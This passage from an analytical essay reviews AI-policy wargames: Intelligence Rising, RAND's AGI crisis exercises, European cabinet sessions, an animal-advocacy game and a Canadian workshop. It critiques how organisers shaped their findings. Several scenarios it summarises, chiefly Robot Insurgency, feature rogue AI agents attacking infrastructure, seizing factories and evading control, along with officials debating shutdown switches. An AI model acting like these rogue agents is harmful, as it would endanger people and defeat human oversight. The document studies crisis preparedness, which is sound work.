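In these games, company and national interests diverge mostly on the American side. The players running American companies spend a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety is, then cut corners on it near the end. American companies act without their government's knowledge far more often than Chinese companies. In quite a few games, an American company agrees to develop autonomous weapons in return for government resources.

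The Chinese teams hardly diverged. The players for Beijing and for Tencent often spent most of their turns at the same table planning joint actions, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and no rule or instruction required them to combine. This is weak evidence about China, since most of the players were European or American and were acting out what they believed about Chinese companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and doubt that confident players were necessarily more accurate.

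The facilitators widened the contrast through their rulings. They treated nationalising an AI company as acceptable in China, but an American attempt had to pass extra dice rolls representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China therefore reflects the facilitators' own view of the two countries. That view may well be correct, but an author could have written it down without running a game.

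Late in the game, American players often chose instead to form a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on deployment and the government defended the company with military force. The government then risks an attack provoked by a deployment it has no power to stop. This problem would not arise with Karnofsky's Magma, a careful company that sees the outside agency as a good actor.

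Elections made the United States look even less reliable. The game has an American election every second turn, decided by a dice roll adjusted for factors such as the economy and civil unrest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no comparable event for China, so China's steadiness is partly a feature of the game. They report that replacing a Democratic president with a Republican was usually very disruptive to existing agreements. The degree of disruption depended on how someone played the new president, and even American players were not good at switching quickly between presidents of different parties. The players may simply have expected a Republican to abandon what a Democrat had signed.

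Gruetzemacher considers the result realistic. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), an interview from the second month of Donald Trump's second term, he said the race depends heavily on who governs in Washington, as the new administration was already showing. He added that AI safety can sometimes survive a change of government if the new one treats it as part of national security.

The facilitators' opinions changed as well. They became more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western states kept their autonomy, because they saw so many safe projects fail when the losing side attacked. But they had decided the outcomes of many of those attacks themselves, so some of what they learned from the games may have reflected their own assumptions.

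Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build similar games and compare the results, which would help separate one group's assumptions from more general patterns. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one such game, about relations between states as they develop and deploy AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recommend narrower games on specific topics. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages Intelligence Rising, has since joined Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to present a game about AI in science over the next five years, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge*.

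### Few actors with both power and understanding

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also conclude that few actors have both the resources to influence AI and an understanding of its risks, and that those few can do great good or harm. The games provide little evidence that few actors have the resources, because the designers had included only organisations they considered powerful.

They had some basis for this choice, since actors in the free-form games who could neither do advanced AI research nor directly regulate it had few useful actions and seldom changed the outcome. But the facilitator decided how much an advocacy group could achieve, so this result partly reflected the facilitator's opinion of such groups. The fixed cast also left out small start-ups, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge were building the most innovative AI. Microsoft got a team mainly because it had invested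 $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

The games are more useful for studying how well players understand the situation. While companies pursued mass automation or the final technology, some government players were still busy with misinformation and data governance. The designers had set up the games so that companies would run ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early. They had not told government players to act late, but in most games those players did, even though many players knew the subject well.

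This is partly because teams get only two actions for every two years of game time, which leaves little room for legislation. American teams sometimes used theirs to try to win the next election. Other governments took strong action on safety at first, then lost interest and turned to other goals. Someone writing a nearcast could easily miss this loss of interest, because a writer testing a safety law has no particular reason to cover the years after it passes, when everyone thinks the problem is solved.

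Groups can also be less imaginative than a single author. Players often objected when a game headed towards a future in which one company had become rich enough to control everything. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the East India Company as a precedent, but they aren't sure whether the players were being realistic or just found the idea too strange. A single author could have written that future without persuading anyone else.

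## Officials in a crisis: RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

Most of the people who played presidents and ministers in Intelligence Rising had probably never worked in government. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give such roles to current and former officials, among others. The RAND exercises are also narrower, since each group holds what amounts to one long meeting about one crisis, whereas an Intelligence Rising group plays through about a decade.

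RAND concentrates on crises because Smith and colleagues think US policy on AGI is more likely to develop as officials respond to particular incidents than to be made mainly in advance. Their reason is that AGI could affect so much, in ways so hard to foresee. Karnofsky's nearcast starts earlier, when a careful company still has months to decide what to do.

### Two hours in one meeting

The players act as members of the Principals Committee. An expert briefs them on the crisis and answers questions. The facilitator, playing the National Security Advisor, then leads a discussion of the government's goals, its options and what might follow, until the group can make a recommendation to the president. After an update, the group repeats these steps. Some groups also "backcast", asking what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

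The committee's imaginary staff present it with courses of action, so the organisers in effect give the players a list of options. Robot Insurgency's first turn already mentions both military options against the suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems, so it is not very surprising that every group discussed China and shutdowns.

RAND asks players only for "light roleplay". They represent the interests of their assigned office, but they needn't stick to those interests or imitate anyone who has held the office. This lets players with useful knowledge speak freely. It also makes the discussion weaker evidence of what a real committee would recommend, because a real defence secretary would want to protect the department and please the president.

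A RAND committee can spend most of an hour on a single decision, which is longer than a president in the AI Futures Project's exercise has for a whole turn. But no opponent responds to what the committee decides. RAND's format is therefore better at showing what participants want to know before they decide, and worse at showing how their decisions turn out.

The method is much older than the current interest in AGI. RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation and then, in the 1990s, attacks on information systems. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, the players in those exercises included senior national security officials and representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries.

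By October 2025, RAND had run nine AGI scenarios a total of 52 times, for over 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven. That works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, an undated page that seems to be later, puts the number of simulations in the "hundreds".

RAND's reports cover fewer games than that. Two of the largest, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, cover 26 games each. The second draws partly on business and civil society exercises. The games in the table below add up to at most 85, and probably fewer, because the reports overlap. RAND has also used the format with cabinet-style groups of officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights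 from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

These five scenarios concern threats to the United States:

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What the response depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rogue AI agents attack vehicles, robots and infrastructure | Who was behind the attack |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company claims to have built it | Whether being first brings a lasting advantage |
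| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI closes the security holes that American spies use, and cyberattacks follow | How capable the Chinese system is, and who is attacking |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes, and others try to acquire similar weapons | How much AI changes biological threats |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | How quickly officials can identify the source |

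### Robot Insurgency before anyone knows who attacked

Fifty people played Robot Insurgency, in four groups of 11 to 14, over two months starting in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and military officers, with people from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies. In two groups, current or former principals played roles they knew from experience.

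The mix of officials and analysts varied widely, from a group made up entirely of officials to one with a single official and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues often say how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't compare officials with analysts. Points raised by all four groups are the safest to use, since they don't seem to depend on who took part.

The scenario opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide, but no one knows who is responsible.

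All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on it. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly seek China's close cooperation while mobilising against it.

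Some invented figures show why the attacker's identity mattered so much. Suppose the only suspects are China and a rogue AI, and the committee must either confront China or cooperate with it. The right choice adds no harm. Confronting China over an attack by an AI adds 100 units of harm, because it risks a war and gives the AI time to spread. Cooperating with China after a Chinese attack adds 40. If p is the probability that China did it, the expected harm is 100(1 − p) from confronting and 40p from cooperating. Confronting is better only when p is above about 71%.

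An official who puts p at 60% and one who puts it at 80% would therefore give the president opposite advice, even if they agreed about everything else. At 60%, cooperating is the better choice, with an expected loss of 24. A reliable answer about the attacker would eliminate that loss.

All the groups worried about further attacks, and players said that uncertainty about these attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. The same figures help explain why. If China is likely to strike again unless stopped, the harm from wrongly cooperating might be 100 instead of 40. The threshold for confronting China then falls from 71% to 50%, and the official who puts p at 60% switches from cooperating to confronting without any new evidence about who attacked.

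Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible and so did not require officials to settle on a value of p. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Carrying them out would be harder. Players in every group questioned whether the government could shut down machines on a large scale, and they didn't know which ones were most at risk. For a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's critical sectors, which include water but don't specify which pumping station to disconnect first.

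### After the AI agents are identified

By the second turn, the committee knows that AI agents are responsible. They have begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want.

Every group now wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. All the groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and thought a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI would help if one already existed. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

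Only one of the four groups noticed that much of this depended on telephone and computer networks that the agents had probably compromised. The committee could not organise a worldwide response if it couldn't trust its own calls. Readers can check this reasoning without knowing how many others would have agreed.

The agents don't communicate with the committee, so players had to guess their motives. Players asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology and of how to talk to it. Keeping the agents silent means RAND doesn't have to ask a person to imitate a superintelligence, but it also prevents players from finding out whether bargaining with one would work.

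Players in two groups agreed that the government would need a plan for talking to the public, but disagreed about what to say. Some thought the emergency might justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that civilians might make matters worse by wrecking equipment that the response depended on.

In every group, some players argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI, and wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the crisis. Such a plan is hard to combine with isolating data centres, because someone would have to decide which ones stayed on and would need to know which of them the agents had already reached.

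The second turn is the same whatever a group recommends in the first, so a wrong first response has no consequences later in the exercise. A group that recommends confronting China and then learns that an AI was responsible can ask for China's help as easily as a group that waited.

The update also removes the main uncertainty by confirming who attacked. Real investigators might still be offering the president a probability after a week.

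### Choices, open questions and inferences

Smith and colleagues organise their results into key issues, capabilities and "playbooks", meaning plans written in advance. Under each heading, they combine what players wanted to do, what players couldn't settle and what the analysts concluded from the discussion. The table separates these for five subjects.

| Subject | What players wanted | What they couldn't settle | What the analysts inferred |
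|---|---|---|---|
| Further attacks | To prevent them, even by disruptive means | Whether more were coming, and how bad they would be | The government needs to find out quickly which weakness an attacker used and how common it is |
| Vulnerable machines | To shut down the riskiest ones | Which ones those were, and whether a coordinated shutdown was possible | The government needs to know what machines are in use and be able to work with their owners |
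| Emergency measures | To act despite the disruption | How much harm the measures would do | Somebody should study the side effects beforehand |
| The public | To avoid panic | Whether civilians should destroy machines | The government should follow how people see the threat |
| The rogue AI | To attack it | What it wanted, and how to communicate with it | The government needs to be able to study AI models quickly |

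The analysts' inferences are mostly sensible, but they carry less weight than a request that every group made explicitly. For example, the analysts inferred the need to follow public opinion from discussions in two groups. When players say they would want to know how the public will react, an analyst could infer that the government should monitor public opinion, or equally that it should prepare something honest to say.

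In their summary, Smith and colleagues prioritize rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a detailed response plan. Players weren't sure what a unit for rapid analysis should look like. They noted that people with the necessary skills mostly work for private companies, so the government might have to borrow them. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing.

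Smith and colleagues describe no budget that would have forced a group to choose between backup power systems and a unit for analysing AI, and players facing an imaginary catastrophe will naturally want both. So their list of requests is better evidence of what a committee would find missing than of what the government should buy first.

### Two Moonshots and the value of being first

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) centres on a company's claim to have built AGI. On the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. On the second, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a threshold that counts as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

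The committee first has to judge whether either claim is believable. China's timetable assumes that a year is enough. The American company has a reason to overstate its progress, since it is asking for help. Karnofsky stipulates that Magma isn't exaggerating, but officials approached by a real Magma would not know whether it was.

Players discussed what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulations, and also saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

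Players disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who gave safety more weight were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The definition of AGI also mattered, because it affected how much time players thought they had. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

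This division complicates the game theory in the earlier sections, because the definition of an equilibrium gives each actor one measure of value, uᵢ, and the members of this committee don't share one. A single committee can include both of the views behind the invented "Plan A" figures, one favouring a deal and the other favouring racing. The US decision then depends on who persuades the president, and a small change in who attends the meeting could affect it as much as a change in the national interest.

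Predd and colleagues emphasise that the government needs to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and that it needs an agreed way to work with the companies before they approach it. Understanding frontier AI would be useful whichever side of the argument was right. They leave open what the cooperation with companies is for, and players who wanted to accelerate would probably use it very differently from those who wanted an entente.

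Karnofsky had warned, without running an exercise, that a government approached in the wrong way might decide to deploy powerful AI before its rivals. Some players in Two Moonshots did react to news of AGI by wanting to go faster. The exercises show that a government could make this choice without being reckless if a few decision-makers sincerely think losing the race is worse than the risks of rushing.

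### Cyber Surprise and the pressure to act early

RAND's Cyber Surprise sessions took place in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes six of them, played by RAND analysts, outside experts and sometimes former senior national security officials.

American intelligence discovers that China has an AI called LING MAO, which automates software engineering and repairs security holes very fast. The United States starts losing access to Chinese networks it has spied on for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and cripple systems in Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove that the Chinese state is responsible. The attacks might instead come from an AI that its operators no longer control, or from someone else exploiting the confusion.

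Many players wanted to act before they knew more. They proposed sabotaging the Chinese system or using the access while it lasted, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it".

Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinese AI in Cyber Surprise closes 30% of the remaining security holes each day. After a week, about 8% of them (0.7⁷) are left. An official who waits that week to learn who is attacking will then know whom to retaliate against but have lost most of the means to do it. Better attribution has no such drawback in Robot Insurgency, where it has only benefits.

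The players didn't know how capable the Chinese system was, and they lacked reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed. They therefore couldn't tell whether the United States was behind.

Players in Intelligence Rising also hacked freely, but in that game the victims could retaliate. Some of RAND's players might have been more careful if they had expected to face a Chinese leader in the next turn who had just discovered the sabotage.

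### A pandemic and a campaign against AI

Viral Uplift has the largest published number of players for a single scenario. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises with 119 people, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

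The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally. They had to decide whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, and consider what would deter an attack or cause a conflict to escalate. Restricting models makes more sense if AI puts biological weapons within reach of many more people, but if it mainly helps a few states that already have laboratories, watching those states may achieve more.

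Despite these open questions, players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which a government would want for a natural pandemic too, regardless of AI. Shenk and colleagues also list monitoring the spread of the technology and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence, which depend more on how the threat develops.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' fears about AI safety and losing their jobs to AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, and cyber intrusion from physical attack, in time to respond. They thought that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication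 from federal agencies or much understanding of the systems under attack.

RAND recommends faster attribution, clearer legal authorities, designated leaders for campaigns that cross jurisdictions, and help for workers who need retraining. One of its takeaways is that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This is an informed opinion that the exercises didn't test, since the players were acting as policymakers. A game in which some players acted as angry workers and others tried to influence them could have tested it, at least a little.

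### What officials add to the nearcast's government

Karnofsky's deployment post assigns most government actions to IAIA, the imagined agency, or to governments acting on its advice. It discusses when an agency should press companies or have projects shut down. The RAND players repeatedly faced the question of whether anyone could do either.

RAND's players lacked information that is available in the nearcast. In the nearcast, IAIA can tell a dangerous project from a safe one well enough to recommend action. RAND's players didn't know which machines were vulnerable, whether a company had really built AGI, or how good their own country's models were. Some of this information would be secret, but private companies hold much of it and have never had to hand it over.

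Their authority was also uncertain. Shutting down infected machines would require cooperation from the companies that make, sell and run them, some of which are abroad. Two Robot Insurgency groups discussed building shutdown switches into products in advance, but worried about security and civil rights. An attacker who stole access to a switch could use it to stop the machines. The rogue AI might reach a networked switch first, so some players wanted the switch built physically into each machine. In Two Moonshots, the most aggressive options would have bypassed normal government procedures, but RAND's summary doesn't list the laws or procedures involved.

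IAIA takes a single position in the nearcast, but committee members in the exercises disagreed with each other. Players could agree on the facts they had and still want opposite policies towards China. Writers could improve a nearcast that says "the government should" do something by asking which official would propose it, which would object, and what each would need to know first.

A careful author could have learned some of this by interviewing officials, including that the government can't easily switch off privately owned machines. But in the exercise, officials meet the obstacles in the order they would arise in a crisis, and have to ask for the missing list when they need it. An interviewer would have to know beforehand to ask about the list.

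### Preparation and prediction

Girven writes that the goal of the exercises "is not prediction but preparedness". On this view, whether rogue agents ever seize factories matters little if the plans made for that crisis also help in others. The measures that do best in the exercises are those that help in crises with different causes, such as backup systems and secure communications.

Girven also describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence about how people reason under uncertainty, and about how the quality of their decisions changes as technology speeds up. Measuring the quality of a decision requires knowing what a good decision would have been. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers know who attacked, but they don't know whether cooperating with China would have stopped the agents, because they haven't written that part and no one plays it.

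Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs of a scenario will eventually let RAND judge which policies are best. But as long as the second turn stays the same whatever the players do, more runs will show more reliably what players ask for, not whether it would work.

Comparing scenarios has a similar limit. The organisers wrote Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare so that the attacker would be hard to identify. The attribution problems in these crises are therefore not three separate findings that the government should invest in attribution. The players' wish for a better understanding of AI systems is more telling because it also came up in Two Moonshots, where nobody attacks anyone, although that scenario also depends on a technical claim that the organisers left uncertain.

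RAND has proposed a better test, in which future players of Robot Insurgency may be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or may face a version in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Smith and colleagues made small changes between the first four runs to sharpen the discussion, but these changes would give players what they had asked for. If groups that know the attacker from the start still can't agree on what to do about China, attribution is worth less than the players thought. They might also know exactly which machines to shut down but find that they have no legal way to do it.

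## Actors missing from the 2022 nearcasts: allies, businesses and civil society

In the Robot Insurgency games that Smith and colleagues ran, the American committee could decide to ask other countries for help or to have companies switch off their machines, but no player represented a country or company that could refuse. Karnofsky's 2022 posts similarly give no separate role to allied countries without a leading AI company, firms that only buy AI, or trade unions.

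A player assigned to such an actor has to work out what it wants and what it can do. The other players then have to respond to it or visibly ignore it. A notetaker can record, for example, that France's player proposed talks twice and got no answer, whereas a written story contains no record of a country the writer forgot.

Inviting someone to an exercise doesn't by itself achieve this. RAND lists industry leaders and international partners among the people its simulations have helped prepare, but a chief executive who plays the Treasury secretary has to speak for the Treasury.

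### European cabinets and FlowGPT

Shamir and colleagues report on three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. On the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer.

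Unlike Karnofsky's IAIA, which judges companies from outside, this cabinet has a stake in the company it has to judge. If the cabinet restricts FlowGPT, it admits that its own oversight failed and damages an asset it helped pay for.

On the first turn, the cabinet has some leverage over a single developer that has taken public money, and that developer can close criminals' accounts or add safeguards. On the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. There are no accounts to close, and nobody can recall downloaded copies.

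The competitor's release also makes any limits on FlowGPT less useful. Suppose strict limits would have prevented 80% of the attacks. If criminals can carry out nine tenths of those attacks with the new model instead, the limits prevent only 8%, while FlowGPT's honest users lose as much as before.

The loss of leverage comes from the scripted second turn, so it is part of the exercise's design and not one of its findings. The officials' discussions are more informative. Shamir and colleagues count six recurring issues but list seven:

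- when the attacks amount to a national crisis
- how to deal with a company that the state has backed
- how to manage risks that the government can't measure itself
- how to prevent misuse of open-weight models
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to bring about lasting reforms
- how widely to share intelligence with other countries

The organisers had more or less guaranteed that the state-backed company and the open-weight model would come up, so the question of when a crisis begins is more interesting. Criminals carry out cyberattacks every day, so it isn't obvious when an increase becomes an emergency. The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, and they wanted governments to agree on triggers beforehand. They also lacked a basic assessment of which systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

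The cabinets depended on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. Governments can probably set disclosure conditions most easily before they pay. Once the crisis has started, a threat to withdraw the money would also hurt the government's own investment.

Officials also debated whether to share intelligence only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiations were too slow during the crisis. But Shamir and colleagues describe no players representing other governments, so the officials were probably predicting how talks would go, not reporting what happened in the exercise. They are well placed to make that prediction, but a joint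 session could test it by having a German and a French cabinet face the same attacks. If FlowGPT were French, the German ministers would have much less reason to protect it.

### Businesses, insurers and unions

In RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, players act as business and civil society leaders dealing with problems caused by AI. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, combine observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and a literature review. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, and they look for actions that others could take under existing laws and market conditions.

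Some of these actions concern the companies that build or use AI. A leading developer could have a separate unit for AI risk and write down its case that a system is safe. A small firm that only uses AI could start by naming an executive responsible for it, listing where the firm uses it, and making sure a person can override important decisions.

Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business, but one customer can seldom achieve much this way. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100, keeps a quarter of any additional revenue as profit, and would have to spend 5 on the safety work its customers demand. Losing customers who provide 10 of that revenue would reduce its profit by 2.5, so it would let them go. It would comply only if the customers who insisted provided more than 20. A large enough group of hospitals could therefore change what the developer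 does, but a hospital that made the demand alone might just lose its supplier.

Each hospital may therefore wait for the others to go first, as in the stag hunt described earlier. An exercise could explore whether they would by having different players act as several buyers and a developer.

Cibralic and colleagues also want employers, unions, charities and community organisations to prepare for job losses, pay for retraining, and give people credible information about AI. If RAND is right about the public distrust behind its Societal Warfare scenario, a union or a church may be able to reassure people when officials can't. Cibralic and colleagues attribute their main conclusion to the literature, interviews and games together, so readers can't tell how much of it depended on role-play. A researcher could have proposed most of these measures from interviews alone.

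### Animal advocates in an AI race

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* gives a fuller account of what happened to civil society groups during play. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to play four rounds over three hours. Most worked in pairs, playing governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, advocates, funders and the media. The organisers had run the AI Futures Project's exercise once unchanged before adapting it.

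The game began in January 2029, with JD Vance as president of the United States. China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the American government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Advocates campaigned heavily against Golden Wing in Africa, but the chicken was cheap and plentiful, and consumers hardly changed what they bought. An attempted undercover investigation in China also failed.

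News that American companies had built AGI came after the second round. Until then, vegan employees at one AI company had some power over how farms used its technology, and they had gone on a strike that briefly succeeded. AGI made them replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them. Meanwhile, meat producers lobbied against the advocates, and some groups lost their tax-exempt status. The United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the pause soon collapsed. By the last round, the two countries were close to a world war.

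Sentient Futures concludes that moves by the great powers and worries about food repeatedly overrode efforts on behalf of animals. This is true of the campaigns, but worries about food also helped one of the movement's goals. Many governments invested in alternative proteins as a strategic food supply, and these products gained ground almost everywhere except the United States. Advocates did better when they could offer frightened governments a secure supply of food than when they appealed to them on animal welfare.

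It is hard to tell how much of the campaigns' failure reflects real weakness. The organisers had chosen a cheap Chinese product as the advocates' main target. AGI arrived halfway through, apparently as a scheduled announcement, and ended the strikers' leverage. Campaigns that need years to change public opinion also had little chance in four rounds, and one participant noted that the usual strategies never had time to play out. Someone also had to decide during the game how African consumers would react.

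One participant also described the animal organisations as "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had worked out a proper strategy. A group with a plan might have done better against the same governments. All 19 participants came from the animal movement, so the indifferent presidents and ministers they played partly reflected how the movement imagines such people.

An earlier run of the animal scenario also ended with the United States and China escalating and animals forgotten. This adds less support than an independent result would, because the same organisers ran both and based them on the same parent game, which centres on a race between the two countries.

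Sentient Futures also mentions two real events that made the game's stranger moments seem less far-fetched. In the game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the American president, and the day after the session, someone assassinated the political activist Charlie Kirk. Earlier that year, an executive order had threatened some organisations' tax-exempt status. The assassination shows that political violence is possible, but gives little evidence about whether a donor to animal charities would attempt it. The executive order came before the game, so players may have taken the idea from the news.

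If Sentient Futures ran the game again, it would require more of the players' actions to concern animals and fewer to concern the AI race. That would probably make the session more useful for planning campaigns, but the game could no longer show whether a government busy with a race would pay any attention to animals, because the rules would force it to. A better test of the movement's weakness would keep the rules, let the advocates prepare, and delay the arrival of AGI by a round or two. If the campaigns still failed, lack of time would be a less likely explanation.

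### What Canadian officials discussed

About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry attended Canada's full-day session in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. CIGI describes small-group discussions of prepared scenarios and a closing discussion, but no assigned roles, so this was not a tabletop exercise.

The scenarios were set in 2030 and ranged from AI that had barely improved to superintelligence that nobody could control. In between were scenarios where one country or company controlled the only superintelligence, or where several competed. The organisers deliberately favoured extreme cases because governments had neglected them, so the participants' alarm is not evidence that those cases are likely.

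Participants suggested many things Canada could do by itself, such as requiring companies to report AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers, treating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure, and keeping important records in a form that would survive an internet shutdown. Such measures might soften a crisis but would not prevent one. CIGI thinks avoiding the worst risks will probably require cooperation among all governments with authority over the most advanced AI companies. It recommends that, if the leading powers refuse, other countries lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later.

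The discussion of a superintelligence under American control shows what the session lost by having no roles. One recommendation was to impose diplomatic and economic sanctions on whoever owned or controlled the system. The group expected that person to be the chief executive of a single company, so Canada would be sanctioning an American business with the most powerful technology in the world. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so somebody playing the president could have immediately threatened those exports and made the Canadian players decide whether they still wanted the sanctions.

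The group that considered a Chinese superintelligence identified no benefits, and one description was "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants were more relaxed about an American one because they regarded the United States as an ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that relationship, some suggested the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side". The exchange showed how little Canada could do if its ally turned against it. In an exercise, someone playing the United States could have kept raising such questions.

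### Who had leverage, and who took it away

Some conclusions recur across these sessions. European officials wanted triggers for declaring a crisis, and participants in Ottawa wanted measurable milestones with responses attached. Both groups, like the American players in Two Moonshots, wanted information that AI companies might not volunteer. The European and Canadian results are not entirely independent, however. Stephen Clare, who co-wrote the European report, had earlier co-written a CIGI paper with Duncan Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote the Canadian report.

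The actors' influence varied much more. It depended on whether others needed something the actor controlled, and in several cases the organisers had a large part in deciding that.

| Actor | What it controlled | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A European cabinet | Funding for FlowGPT's developer | Criminals could switch to an open-weight model | The organisers, before play |
| The EU in the Warsaw game | Access to its market | China offered cage-free chicken | Probably the players |
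| Vegan employees in the Warsaw game | Their own labour | AGI made them replaceable, and they lost their jobs | Apparently the organisers, then the US players |
| Advocates in Africa in the Warsaw game | Appeals to consumers | Consumers preferred the low price | Probably the facilitator |
| Canada | Its support for sanctions or agreements | Nobody responded | Nobody |

The EU had the most success. It blocked imports of Golden Wing chicken, and China offered a cage-free version to gain access. The European cabinets in the FlowGPT sessions could not block an open-weight model in the same way, because anyone with an internet connection can download one. A writer who gives European regulators an important role in a scenario should therefore check whether the AI company needs Europe for customers, money or chips.

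### Whether a seat exaggerates an actor's influence

One objection to such exercises is that they make minor actors look important. Someone who has travelled to a session expects to do something, and the other players are usually polite enough to listen, whereas a real president may never meet the head of an animal charity.

The Warsaw advocates had seats and still lost most of their fights, so a seat doesn't guarantee influence. But the objection does apply to the subject of the game. The American government used one of its first actions to ban cultivated meat, which seems an odd priority for a president racing to build AGI but makes more sense when the players work on animal issues. The exercise may therefore have exaggerated how much governments would think about animal advocates.

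Exercises can also make powerful actors feel weaker than they are. Slides by Cussins (2019), then at the Future of Life Institute, mention a role-play about AI futures in which players felt they had too few tools even when their positions seemed very powerful. They also found it hard to act decisively when sectors or even members of one group failed to coordinate. Channels for monitoring and communication helped. A player who doesn't know what a minister can legally do, or has no time to consult anyone, may underuse the role's powers.

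Organisers could check whether a minor actor matters by running the same game again without it. If removing the advocates changes neither the governments' choices nor the ending, their role mattered mainly to the people who played it.

### One player for a divided public

The opposite objection is that one person cannot represent a divided public. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the person playing the press and public might decide that people are angry about losing their jobs. But real people would disagree about whether to blame the companies, the government or China, and a politician could exploit that disagreement.

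In the Warsaw game, some advocates represented welfare groups, which try to improve conditions on farms, and others represented rights groups, which oppose using animals at all. The two sides formed a coalition early on, and it became essential when major funders stopped supporting the rights groups. If one player had represented the whole movement, the funders could not have cut off only one side of it.

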